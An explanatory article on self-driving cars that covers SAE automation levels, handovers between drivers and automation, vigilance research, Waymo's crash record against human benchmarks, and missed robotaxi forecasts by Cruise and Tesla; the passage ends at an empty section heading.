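# Self-driving cars on real roads and the hand-off of control between people and machines

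## Who is driving: levels of automation and how control changes hands

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which hardware and software steer, brake, accelerate and respond to traffic for some or all of a journey. The term covers taxis that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, as well as private cars that keep their lane and their distance on a main road while the owner is supposed to keep watching. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, started in 2009 as a Google project and opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body.

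Most automated cars still need a person, whether to watch the road constantly, respond to an alarm, or give advice from a remote office. Psychologists studied the difficulties of such work among radar operators and control-room staff decades before carmakers gave it to drivers.

### The levels

The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineers' association that writes standards for the vehicle industry. The taxonomy sorts driving automation into six levels, most of which differ in who watches the road and who acts when the system fails.

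| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Car with emergency braking only |
| 1 | Person and system | Person | Person | Car with adaptive cruise control |
| 2, partial automation | System | Person | Person | Ford with BlueCruise |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person, when asked | Mercedes-Benz with Drive Pilot |
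| 4, driverless operation | System | System | System | Waymo taxi |
| 5 | System | System | System, wherever a person could drive | None yet |

The big change comes between Levels 2 and 3. BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, steers and holds its speed, but Level 2 systems can recognise only some road events, so the driver has to watch for the rest. With Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, the driver may look away but must take over when asked. IIHS notes that Level 3 cars are very rare. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software together are called an automated driving system (ADS) because they do the whole driving task within stated conditions.

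Those conditions make up the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions a manufacturer designs a system for. One of SAE International's examples is a system for slow traffic on motorways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. The domain matters as much as the level. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because barriers keep everything else out of their way, while a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather would have a much harder task. Level 3 and 4 systems must also prevent their own use outside their domain, whereas at Level 2 the driver decides whether the road is suitable.

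When a trip cannot continue, a person or the automated system has to bring the vehicle to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. A Level 4 car does this without help, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder or stopping in its lane. At Level 3 the job falls to the person, although some Level 3 cars can do it where there is a clear shoulder. "Minimal" is relative, since a car stopped in a live traffic lane may have reached this condition and still block traffic.

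A level records what the manufacturer intends, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could establish a car's level. Someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is therefore still classified as the person who will take over. A prototype that its maker intends for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a safety driver (a person paid to supervise the test car and intervene) sits behind the wheel, doing much the same work as the owner of a Level 2 car. The level indicates who is meant to be responsible, not how well the car drives or whether anyone is paying attention.

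### Five ways for control to pass

The most orderly hand-off starts with a takeover request, the signal a Level 3 car gives when it needs the person to drive. If a radar sensor fails, for example, the car keeps driving for several seconds at a lower speed while the person puts down the phone and takes the wheel. Until the signal comes, the person doesn't have to watch the road but must be able to notice the signal. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can notice without monitoring it. If nobody responds, the car may stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. Whether several seconds are enough depends on how quickly people take over, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across earlier studies.

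Drivers also step in without being asked. This is the normal arrangement at Level 2, where the driver brakes on seeing that the car is not slowing for an obstacle. There may be no alarm, because the system may not have recognised the obstacle. Even at Level 3, the person has to act without a request when a fault is easy to feel, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side. They are not expected to notice less obvious faults, such as missing glass in a wing mirror.

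Sometimes the system stops working without advance warning. In one of SAE International's examples, a camera fault prevents a Level 1 steering feature from detecting the lane markings. A message appears on the console just as the steering assistance ends, and the driver must steer at once. A driver who is looking elsewhere learns of the fault from the movement of the car.

A driver can also take control by accident. Features at Levels 1 to 3 disengage immediately when the driver requests it. At Level 3, this is useful because the driver may have noticed a fault that the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. But drivers often make the request by pushing the wheel or a pedal, which they can also do unintentionally. The automation then turns off while the driver believes it is still working. A Level 4 system does not have to disengage immediately. In a tight curve, for example,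 it may release the steering only gradually, as the driver's movements show that he or she is driving again.

When a car with nobody at the wheel has difficulty, a remote person can help by assisting or by driving. In remote assistance, the person responds to the car's queries or suggests a path, and the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving. For example, a remote assistant might look through the cameras at an object in the lane, see that it is an empty bag, and instruct the car to proceed. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes directly, which SAE International does not count as automation. SAE also classes a system as Level 3, not Level 4, if it relies even occasionally on a remote person to take over when it fails, including when the driver's seat is empty.

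### Why watching is harder than driving

Steering gives a person constant feedback. Each small correction requires a look at the road, and if their attention lapses, the car soon drifts towards the edge of the lane. Someone who only watches can lose attention for minutes without any consequence to remind them.

The classic evidence comes from wartime radar research. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why operators in British military aircraft were missing German submarines on their screens. His clock test, published in 1948, simplified the task. Participants watched a dial on which a single pointer moved in small jumps, about one a second. At rare and irregular intervals the pointer made a double jump, and the participant had to press a button. A session typically lasted two hours. After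 about half an hour, people missed noticeably more of the double jumps and responded more slowly to the ones they caught.

Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare events the vigilance decrement. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people made mistakes in sessions of that length, so lack of effort does not explain the decrement. Mackworth found that shorter work periods, breaks and feedback improved performance, as did amphetamines in the short term. The review *The vigilance decrement* presents similar curves from other laboratories, which used about thirty signals an hour. The effect also appears with more realistic displays. In a study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people watched a simulated air-traffic screen for two hours, with ten signals in each half hour, and their detection times rose significantly.

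The clock test is good evidence that people get worse at watching over time, but it is poor evidence of how fast this happens in a car. *Beyond detection rate* points out that a count of missed signals mixes failing attention with response bias, a growing reluctance to press the button when in doubt. The outcome is the same for a car about to hit something, though the remedy might differ. A road also offers more to look at than a blank dial, which should help the driver, but a good Level 2 system makes serious errors far less often than thirty times an hour, which should make them harder to catch.

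Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine less after finding it reliable. It differs from the vigilance decrement, which comes from time spent watching. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long period. A rest break may help a tired driver, but it doesn't address complacency because it gives the driver no new reason to check the system. This is one reason for driver monitoring, which uses sensors in the steering wheel or a cabin camera to detect whether the driver is attentive.

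Either problem can make the driver lose situation awareness, which is knowing what is around the car, what it means and what will happen next. All three matter at a handover. A driver who looks up and sees brake lights has the first, but may need longer to understand that the lane ahead is closed, and even longer to judge whether the lorry alongside will leave a gap.

Mode confusion occurs when a driver does not know which functions are active. It can easily arise in cars because one vehicle may offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated parking at Level 4, each with different duties for the driver. Bainbridge compared this to a human team that has not settled who is responsible for what. An accidental override is an especially bad case, because the system may have stopped steering while the driver still relies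 on it to steer.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London. Her short paper dealt mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft, and she based its argument on other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own.

The argument begins with designers, who see human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. More importantly, operators still have to do whatever designers could not work out how to automate. Their two remaining jobs are to check that the automatic system is working and to take over when it is not.

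Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge reasoned that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Yet when the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

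Knowledge deteriorates in a similar way. People best recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. An operator also needs time to form a current picture of the process. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what was happening. Someone who must act suddenly doesn't have this time and must decide with minimal information.

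Checking the machine is no easier. She concluded from the vigilance experiments that nobody can watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. That overstates the clock data, which show more misses but not a complete failure. Automatic alarms can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Keeping a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Checking is also difficult in principle, because the operator has to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides faster and better than the operator.

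Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also recommended regular periods of manual control and practice on simulators. She wanted equipment to fail obviously, because automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she preferred that the system do it automatically. Where failures unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and if none was possible and failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

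Her own paper also contains evidence that automation can support a person who is busy. In one set of experiments, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. In another, pilots facing an aircraft emergency planned more deeply with the autopilot on, perhaps because it left them free to think. Her argument applies most strongly to a person who has nothing to do.

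The argument applies only partly to cars. A driver who uses automation only on motorways still practises on other roads, so skill may fade more slowly than in a control room, if it fades at all. But the driver has seconds to respond, where many plant operators have minutes, and usually has no special training. A car is also easier to shut down than an aircraft, which makes the minimal risk condition possible, but it has to stop among other moving vehicles.

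### Two questions that need separate answers

The question of how safe self-driving cars are is therefore two questions. The first is how well the machine drives alone. Comparing a driverless fleet's crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads can largely answer it. The second is how well the machine and a person drive together, which also depends on whether the person is watching, knows what the car is doing and acts in time.

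IIHS separates driverless operation from human-supervised operation. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that its researchers judged serious enough for a police report, 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 under human supervision. Its finding that the driverless cars crash less often than people does not extend to Level 2 cars, where it sees different risks: the monotony of supervising tires people's attention, and many drivers trust the technology too much. Likewise, a supervised car's clean record does not show that the car can drive safely on its own, because an alert driver may keep correcting mistakes that might soon cause a crash with the seat empty.

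Improving the automation can even make the car and driver together less safe. If a car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver, who has learned to expect trouble, misses one error in a hundred, an error goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. If the manufacturer then cuts the errors to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses one in five, an error goes uncaught every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. These numbers are invented, and drivers may not relax that much. Researchers have to measure the driver and the car together to find out.

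## Waymo's crash record without a driver

Waymo's taxis offer the best evidence on how well a machine drives alone, because the company publishes how far they go. According to Waymo's online safety data hub, they had covered 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles with no human driver, by the end of June 2026. They have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to over the same distance on similar streets. How many fewer depends on how the comparison is made, and the record can't yet show whether the cars are involved in fewer deaths.

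### How to build the comparison

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. Comparing two rates is fair only if they count the same kind of crash and cover miles of similar difficulty.

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file under the Standing General Order, which requires companies in the US to report crashes involving automated driving. It takes human drivers' crashes from state databases of police reports. A company may have to report a scrape that no ordinary driver would report to the police, so Waymo focuses on outcomes that both sources record fairly well: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious or fatal injury. It counts these regardless of fault. It leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or nothing touched it, because police data don't count such vehicles either.

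The human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers, adjusted to match the fleet's places and conditions. It covers only passenger vehicles on the types of road in Waymo's figures, which exclude freeways. It also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a fleet's rate is a rate per vehicle. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing an average fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look more than 70% worse than average.

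The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore divides the human injury-crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by about 47%. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes. Some of those probably go unreported too, so leaving them out favours human drivers in the comparison.

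The last step is to reweight the human crash rate to match where Waymo's cars drive. Suppose an invented city has 6 crashes per million miles in its dense centre and 2 in its suburbs, and people do a quarter of their driving in the centre. The city's average is 3. If a taxi fleet does three quarters of its driving in the centre, human drivers on the same routes would average 5, so 5 is the fairer benchmark. Waymo divides the map into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each by the miles its cars drive there. It cannot do the same for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

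### Why raw counts mislead

A crash count without mileage mostly reflects the size of the fleet. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025, and another 186 in 2026 by the time the Los Angeles Times published *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But Waymo's reported crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026.

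Some of that apparent fall may come from a change in the reporting rules. On 16 June 2025 NHTSA amended the order to set minimum damage thresholds, so companies no longer had to report many minor crashes. Waymo (2025) had to adapt its own hub to the change.

The reports also mix trivial events with serious ones. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Some crashes appear more than once because companies file updates and a fleet owner and its contractor may both have to report. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that early reports may be incomplete or unverified. NHTSA designed the order to find defects, and it works for that purpose without mileage data.

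Disengagement counts, which record how often a test driver took over from the automation, are even less suitable. Companies testing in California reported them for years alongside their test mileage. But each company chose its own routes and vehicles, and nervous test drivers take over more often than relaxed ones. A company could halve its count by moving its tests to quieter roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, though waiting longer might make the tests more dangerous. As Lin and colleagues note, California's Department of Motor Vehicles describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not comparisons between companies.

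### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury. The table shows injury crashes per million miles, then the difference from the benchmark for all three outcomes.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes | Benchmark, injury crashes | Any injury | Airbag | Serious injury or death |
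|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −82% | −95% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −77% | −90% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −84% | −94% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −77% | −100% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | −90% | −100% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | −92% | −100% |

At the benchmark rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 57 such crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's rounded rate of 0.01 gives about 3. A count that small could easily have been higher or lower by chance, but even the top of its 95% interval, which runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, is some 85% below the benchmark. The results for individual cities are much weaker evidence. In Atlanta, the benchmark implies only about two serious-injury crashes, and a fleet of average human drivers would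 have none about one time in seven.

The 32% correction affects the percentage reduction less than the number of crashes avoided. Without it, the overall benchmark for injury crashes would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Without the correction, that estimate would drop to roughly 510. In a company post, Waymo (2026) turned the estimate into "at least 841 people" who avoided injury and called the data unequivocal. The figure is the difference between a modelled benchmark and the crashes that occurred, so nobody can identify or count those people.

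The results also vary with the type of crash. These are injury crashes across all five areas:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
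| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes, and the reduction in those that deploy an airbag is even smaller, at 41%. This is probably because another driver usually runs into the Waymo car. Software that stops for red lights and monitors all sides can avoid most crashes at intersections, but it can do little about a distracted driver approaching from behind while the car waits at a light.

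### The IIHS study

IIHS checked the record by a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July preprint awaiting peer review. The researchers merged 1,692 records in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 into 977 separate incidents. They then removed those that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736 incidents across all companies.

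The three researchers then read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They disregarded damage to expensive sensors, because a light knock can cause it. They judged that a crash would probably have gone unreported if someone complained of pain but left the scene. They counted every airbag deployment and every "maybe" as reportable. When no two of them agreed, all three discussed the case. This method is subjective, but it avoids having to estimate the number of unreported crashes, because it judges Waymo's crashes by the standard people use when deciding whether to report their own.

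The researchers judged only 22% of the crashes reportable. The federal data gave these judgments some outside support, with police involvement noted in 68% of the crashes judged reportable, 42% of those judged possibly reportable and 16% of the rest.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same four urban areas had 4.06 per million, excluding interstates and freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would be expected to have 1.9. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been much lower than the human rate. By June 2026 Waymo had driven nearly forty times as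 many miles in Austin.

The study also supports the explanation for front-to-rear crashes. In two-vehicle crashes of this type, Waymo's cars ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human-driven cars did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The uncertainty interval for the 40% figure just includes no difference.

The two sources are furthest apart in Austin, where the study had only two Waymo crashes. It had 25 in San Francisco, yet it found 35% fewer crashes there while Waymo reports 90% fewer. Part of that gap arises because the two figures count different kinds of crashes. Teoh and colleagues' 35% covers police-reportable crashes of every severity. For injuries alone, their figures give a reduction of about 76%.

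Much of the remaining difference comes from the areas compared. During the study period Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city of San Francisco, but the human figures cover the whole urbanised area, including Oakland. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets its cars use. Dividing the study's human injury rates by 0.68, as Waymo does, gives 1.96 per million miles for Phoenix and 2.54 for Los Angeles, almost the same as Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49. For San Francisco it gives only 1.87, against Waymo's 6.71.

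So Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times as high for reasons that have little to do with unreported crashes. A higher figure makes sense for a crowded city centre, and Waymo publishes the mileage and crash data for each map cell so that others can check it. But the choice of benchmark still affects the result. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% lower than its own benchmark, but would be about 64% lower than a benchmark of 1.87.

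The federal mileage estimates may also have made Waymo look worse in San Francisco. Between 2023 and 2024, the estimate for human drivers in the area jumped from 8.2 to 10.5 billion miles, while police-reported crashes fell by only 4%. The human crash rate therefore dropped by a quarter. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage. They used the figures as published, and their overall conclusion held when they tested it.

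Across all areas, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers according to Teoh and colleagues, and 82% fewer according to Waymo. The underlying rates differ more. Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo's own figures are 0.67 and 3.77. Both of Waymo's figures are about two and a half times as high because it counts minor alleged injuries that the researchers screened out, and raises the human rate to match. It is reassuring that two different treatments of unreported crashes lead to nearly the same ratio, but the sample is small, so the match could be partly luck. The study by Teoh and colleagues had 14 Waymo crashes with a known injury and seven more of unknown severity. If all seven caused injuries, the reduction would shrink to about 72%.

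### Peer-reviewed rates, insurance claims and crash mix

Waymo's researchers published the hub's method in a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million rider-only miles. Kusano, who oversees safety data research at Waymo, and his colleagues divided the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction at intersections. An earlier paper on 7.1 million miles had found 80% fewer injury crashes. The reduction has stayed close to 80% while the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold, so the early result was probably not luck. The peer reviewers found the method sound but did not collect the data again.

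Insurance claims provide a measure of safety that doesn't depend on police reports. Researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted third-party liability claims, in which someone outside the insured car seeks payment for damage or injury. Jang (2026) reports in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that they found nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims in 25.3 million miles. These claim rates were 88% and 92% lower than those for human-driven vehicles in the same areas, which implies that human drivers would have produced about 75 property-damage claims and 25 bodily-injury claims over the same distance.

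Claims are also a better measure of responsibility than crash counts, because people tend to claim against the party they blame. In the study's comparison with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic braking and similar aids, Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Newer equipment alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. The injury figure is imprecise, however, because there were only two injury claims.

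*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that automated vehicles and human drivers have. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it could include every company that files federal reports. Jang used a language model to sort written crash descriptions into standard types, then compared 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Because the two sources have different reporting thresholds, Jang repeated the comparison with several definitions of a reportable crash and kept only the differences that appeared every time.

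Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for Waymo's driverless cars than for human drivers, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. Single-vehicle crashes made up 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, the driverless car was struck about eight times as often as it ran into the other vehicle, while for human drivers the two are equally common.

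These findings fit the hub's pattern, but they cannot show that driverless cars crash less often, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix of types. The language model also assigned only about 74% of crashes to the right type where Jang could check it. Its errors biased the data against the single-vehicle result, but the result for turning crashes is harder to verify. The study also doesn't settle whether driverless cars contribute to rear-end crashes by braking sharply. Jang saw no sign of this in how often the cars were stationary at impact, but a car that has just braked hard may still be moving when someone hits it.

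### What the record can say about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even this mileage is weak evidence about the death rate. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the US research institute RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than human drivers'.

Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile. The probability of having none in *n* miles is then e^(−*rn*). A fleet as deadly as human drivers could still go *n* miles without a death by luck, so Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance at which the chance of this is only 5%. Setting e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *n* = −ln(0.05)/*r*, or about 3.0/*r*. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is 275 million miles.

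Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to that, but the formula applies only when there have been no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, a collision of at least five vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo car, killed one person. Later that year in Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car, was thrown into the road and died. In August 2026, a Waymo car was among the vehicles in a Dallas crash that killed a pedestrian. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three crashes.

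Leaving these deaths out because Waymo was not at fault would bias the comparison, since the human rate of 1.09 includes deaths in crashes where one of the drivers did nothing wrong, such as a driver waiting at a light who is hit by a speeding car. A fair comparison has to either judge fault for both Waymo and human drivers or ignore it for both, and police databases make judging fault difficult.

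Each death increases the distance needed for the same level of confidence, to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. Even then, the national rate is a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes freeways and counts deaths, while the natural measure for Waymo is the number of its cars involved in fatal crashes.

In the four urban areas studied by Teoh and colleagues, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been in about six fatal crashes over the miles they drove through June 2026. They were in two, the San Francisco and Arizona crashes. If six is the right expectation, two or fewer would happen by chance about 6% of the time. This leans in Waymo's favour, but the calculation is rough and assumes that the newspaper's list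 is complete and that the wider urban areas are a fair match.

Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistical result on deaths alone, so it combines deaths with serious injuries. The 95% reduction is for this combined category and does not mean 95% fewer deaths. If the category includes both of the earlier fatal crashes, they make up two of only about three Waymo crashes in it. Among human drivers, fatal crashes seem to make up closer to one in ten.

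Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is indirect evidence that the software would prevent many common fatal crashes. Because the original crashes involved only human drivers, however, the test cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

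### Objections to the record

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo. Quartz (2026) reports calls for more independent evaluation, and sceptics point out that companies have a motive to underreport crashes or play them down. Waymo replies that federal law requires it to report crashes, that its injury and airbag counts come from public reports, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Lin and colleagues note that only the operator has the full mileage and sensor records, so the company best able to do the analysis also has the strongest interest in the result.

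The IIHS study is only partly independent. The institute funded it and its researchers judged the crashes themselves, but the mileage came from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily, and the crash descriptions came from the companies. Relying on company descriptions can affect the findings. In 26 of the crashes Jang studied, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model, using the companies' descriptions, classified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven. The IIHS researchers may be harder to mislead, but they worked from the same kind of text. Required mileage reports and uncensored descriptions, both of which Teoh and colleagues recommend, would increase trust more than another analysis of the existing files.

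The figures exclude freeways, but this doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the human benchmark excludes them too. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Until it has driven more, the record provides little evidence about safety on freeways, where speeds are higher and stopping in a lane is more dangerous. It also provides little evidence about driving in snow, which is rare in all five areas. The figures don't apply to other companies, including Tesla, whose driverless miles need to be assessed separately.

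Some critics think the human benchmark is too easy to beat because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo answers that its benchmark measures the change from today's traffic, which includes such drivers, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. The average is therefore a sound benchmark for whether the taxis reduce injuries in a city, but a careful driver can't use it to judge whether taking a Waymo would be safer than driving. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a lower crash rate than the human average does not by itself make a vehicle safe.

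Empty taxis also complicate the comparison, because a human-driven car always has someone in it who might be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars had nobody on board. Of the empty cars, 81% were in crashes that caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the occupied ones. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash causes an injury. But they can't explain most of the lower crash rate, because airbags in Waymo's cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

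### Failures that a crash rate misses

Waymo has issued recalls over flooded roads and construction zones. A car that drives into deep water may stall without hitting anything, so it would not be counted among injury or airbag crashes even if a passenger had been in danger. These situations are also rare enough that they would barely affect an average over hundreds of millions of miles. Crash counts also miss many cases of cars illegally passing school buses or blocking streets, because these often cause no collision.

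Such errors matter more in a fleet than in one person's driving because every car running the same software may make the same mistake, such as misjudging a flood, at the same time. A software update can repair the whole fleet at once or introduce a new fault in every car. The hub combines crashes from all of Waymo's past software versions, so a fault in the latest one might take months to show in the totals. According to *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), in The Star, the company's cars keep meeting situations they cannot handle as it expands to 15 US cities and beyond.

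Other failures do appear in the crash rate, but without important details. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child at about 6 mph in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, opened an inquiry. In Waymo's statistics this is one more pedestrian injury, in a category where the company has seven against an expected 93.

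Waymo claimed that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car carries more than five times as much energy at that speed as at 6 mph, so if the estimate is right, the car's quick braking probably spared the child a worse injury. The estimate comes from Waymo's own model of how quickly an attentive driver responds to a hazard.

Careful driving involves more than reacting quickly once a child has stepped out. A driver who sees parked cars and children outside a school may slow down before a child steps into the road. If the model gives the human driver the same approach speed as the Waymo car, it leaves out that choice. To judge whether a careful driver would have avoided the collision altogether, investigators would need to know how fast attentive drivers pass that school when children are arriving.

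## Forecasts and results: Cruise and Tesla's Robotaxi

Driverless taxis now work in parts of some cities, as Waymo's record shows, but they arrived later and on a much smaller scale than the industry had promised. Several companies named the year when the public would ride in them, but in most cases that year passed with no service, or with a person still supervising.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), reached driverless service but lost it after a single collision. Tesla, the electric-car maker run by Elon Musk, began taking staff out of its taxis in January 2026. Tesla reports that the driverless cars have injured nobody, but that claim depends heavily on how it counts.

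### Eight forecasts

| Date | Who | Forecast | Result by the stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Waymo was giving rides to selected Phoenix residents, with a safety driver |
| August 2016 | Mark Fields, Ford | A high-volume car with no steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing service in 2021 | A small Miami trial, with safety drivers |
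| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | People drove almost all of them, and Lyft had sold its self-driving unit |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive |
| November 2017 | GM | Cruise will launch a taxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise had postponed the launch |
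| April 2019 | Elon Musk | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None |
| July 2025 | Elon Musk | Rides available to about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Service in two metropolitan areas, with staff in the cars |
| January 2026 | Tesla | Seven more markets by mid-2026 | No service in at least two, Phoenix and Las Vegas |

Some of these forecasts were more accurate than others. Brin, a co-founder of Google, was arguably right because he did not promise an empty driver's seat, although the public had to wait until 2020 for a driverless ride. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022, two and a half years after GM's deadline. Ford's partner in the Miami trial, Argo AI, closed later that year when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it.

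Musk's forecasts missed by more. Most of his million robotaxis were to be cars that customers already owned, converted by a software update. The obstacle was the unfinished software, not the number of cars. In 2018 he said that Tesla could have made the coast-to-coast drive on time, but only with code written specially for the route. At the end of 2025, eight years after the deadline, a Tesla owner named David Moss reported crossing from Los Angeles to South Carolina without taking over, though he still had to watch the road.

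Musk qualified his 2025 forecast with "probably" and made it subject to regulators' approval. Jacobs (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that after the deadline the robotaxis were still running only in Austin, Texas, and that a limited service in the San Francisco Bay Area needed human drivers. Even if the two services covered every resident of both areas, they would reach about 3% of the US population.

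### The fleets in late 2026

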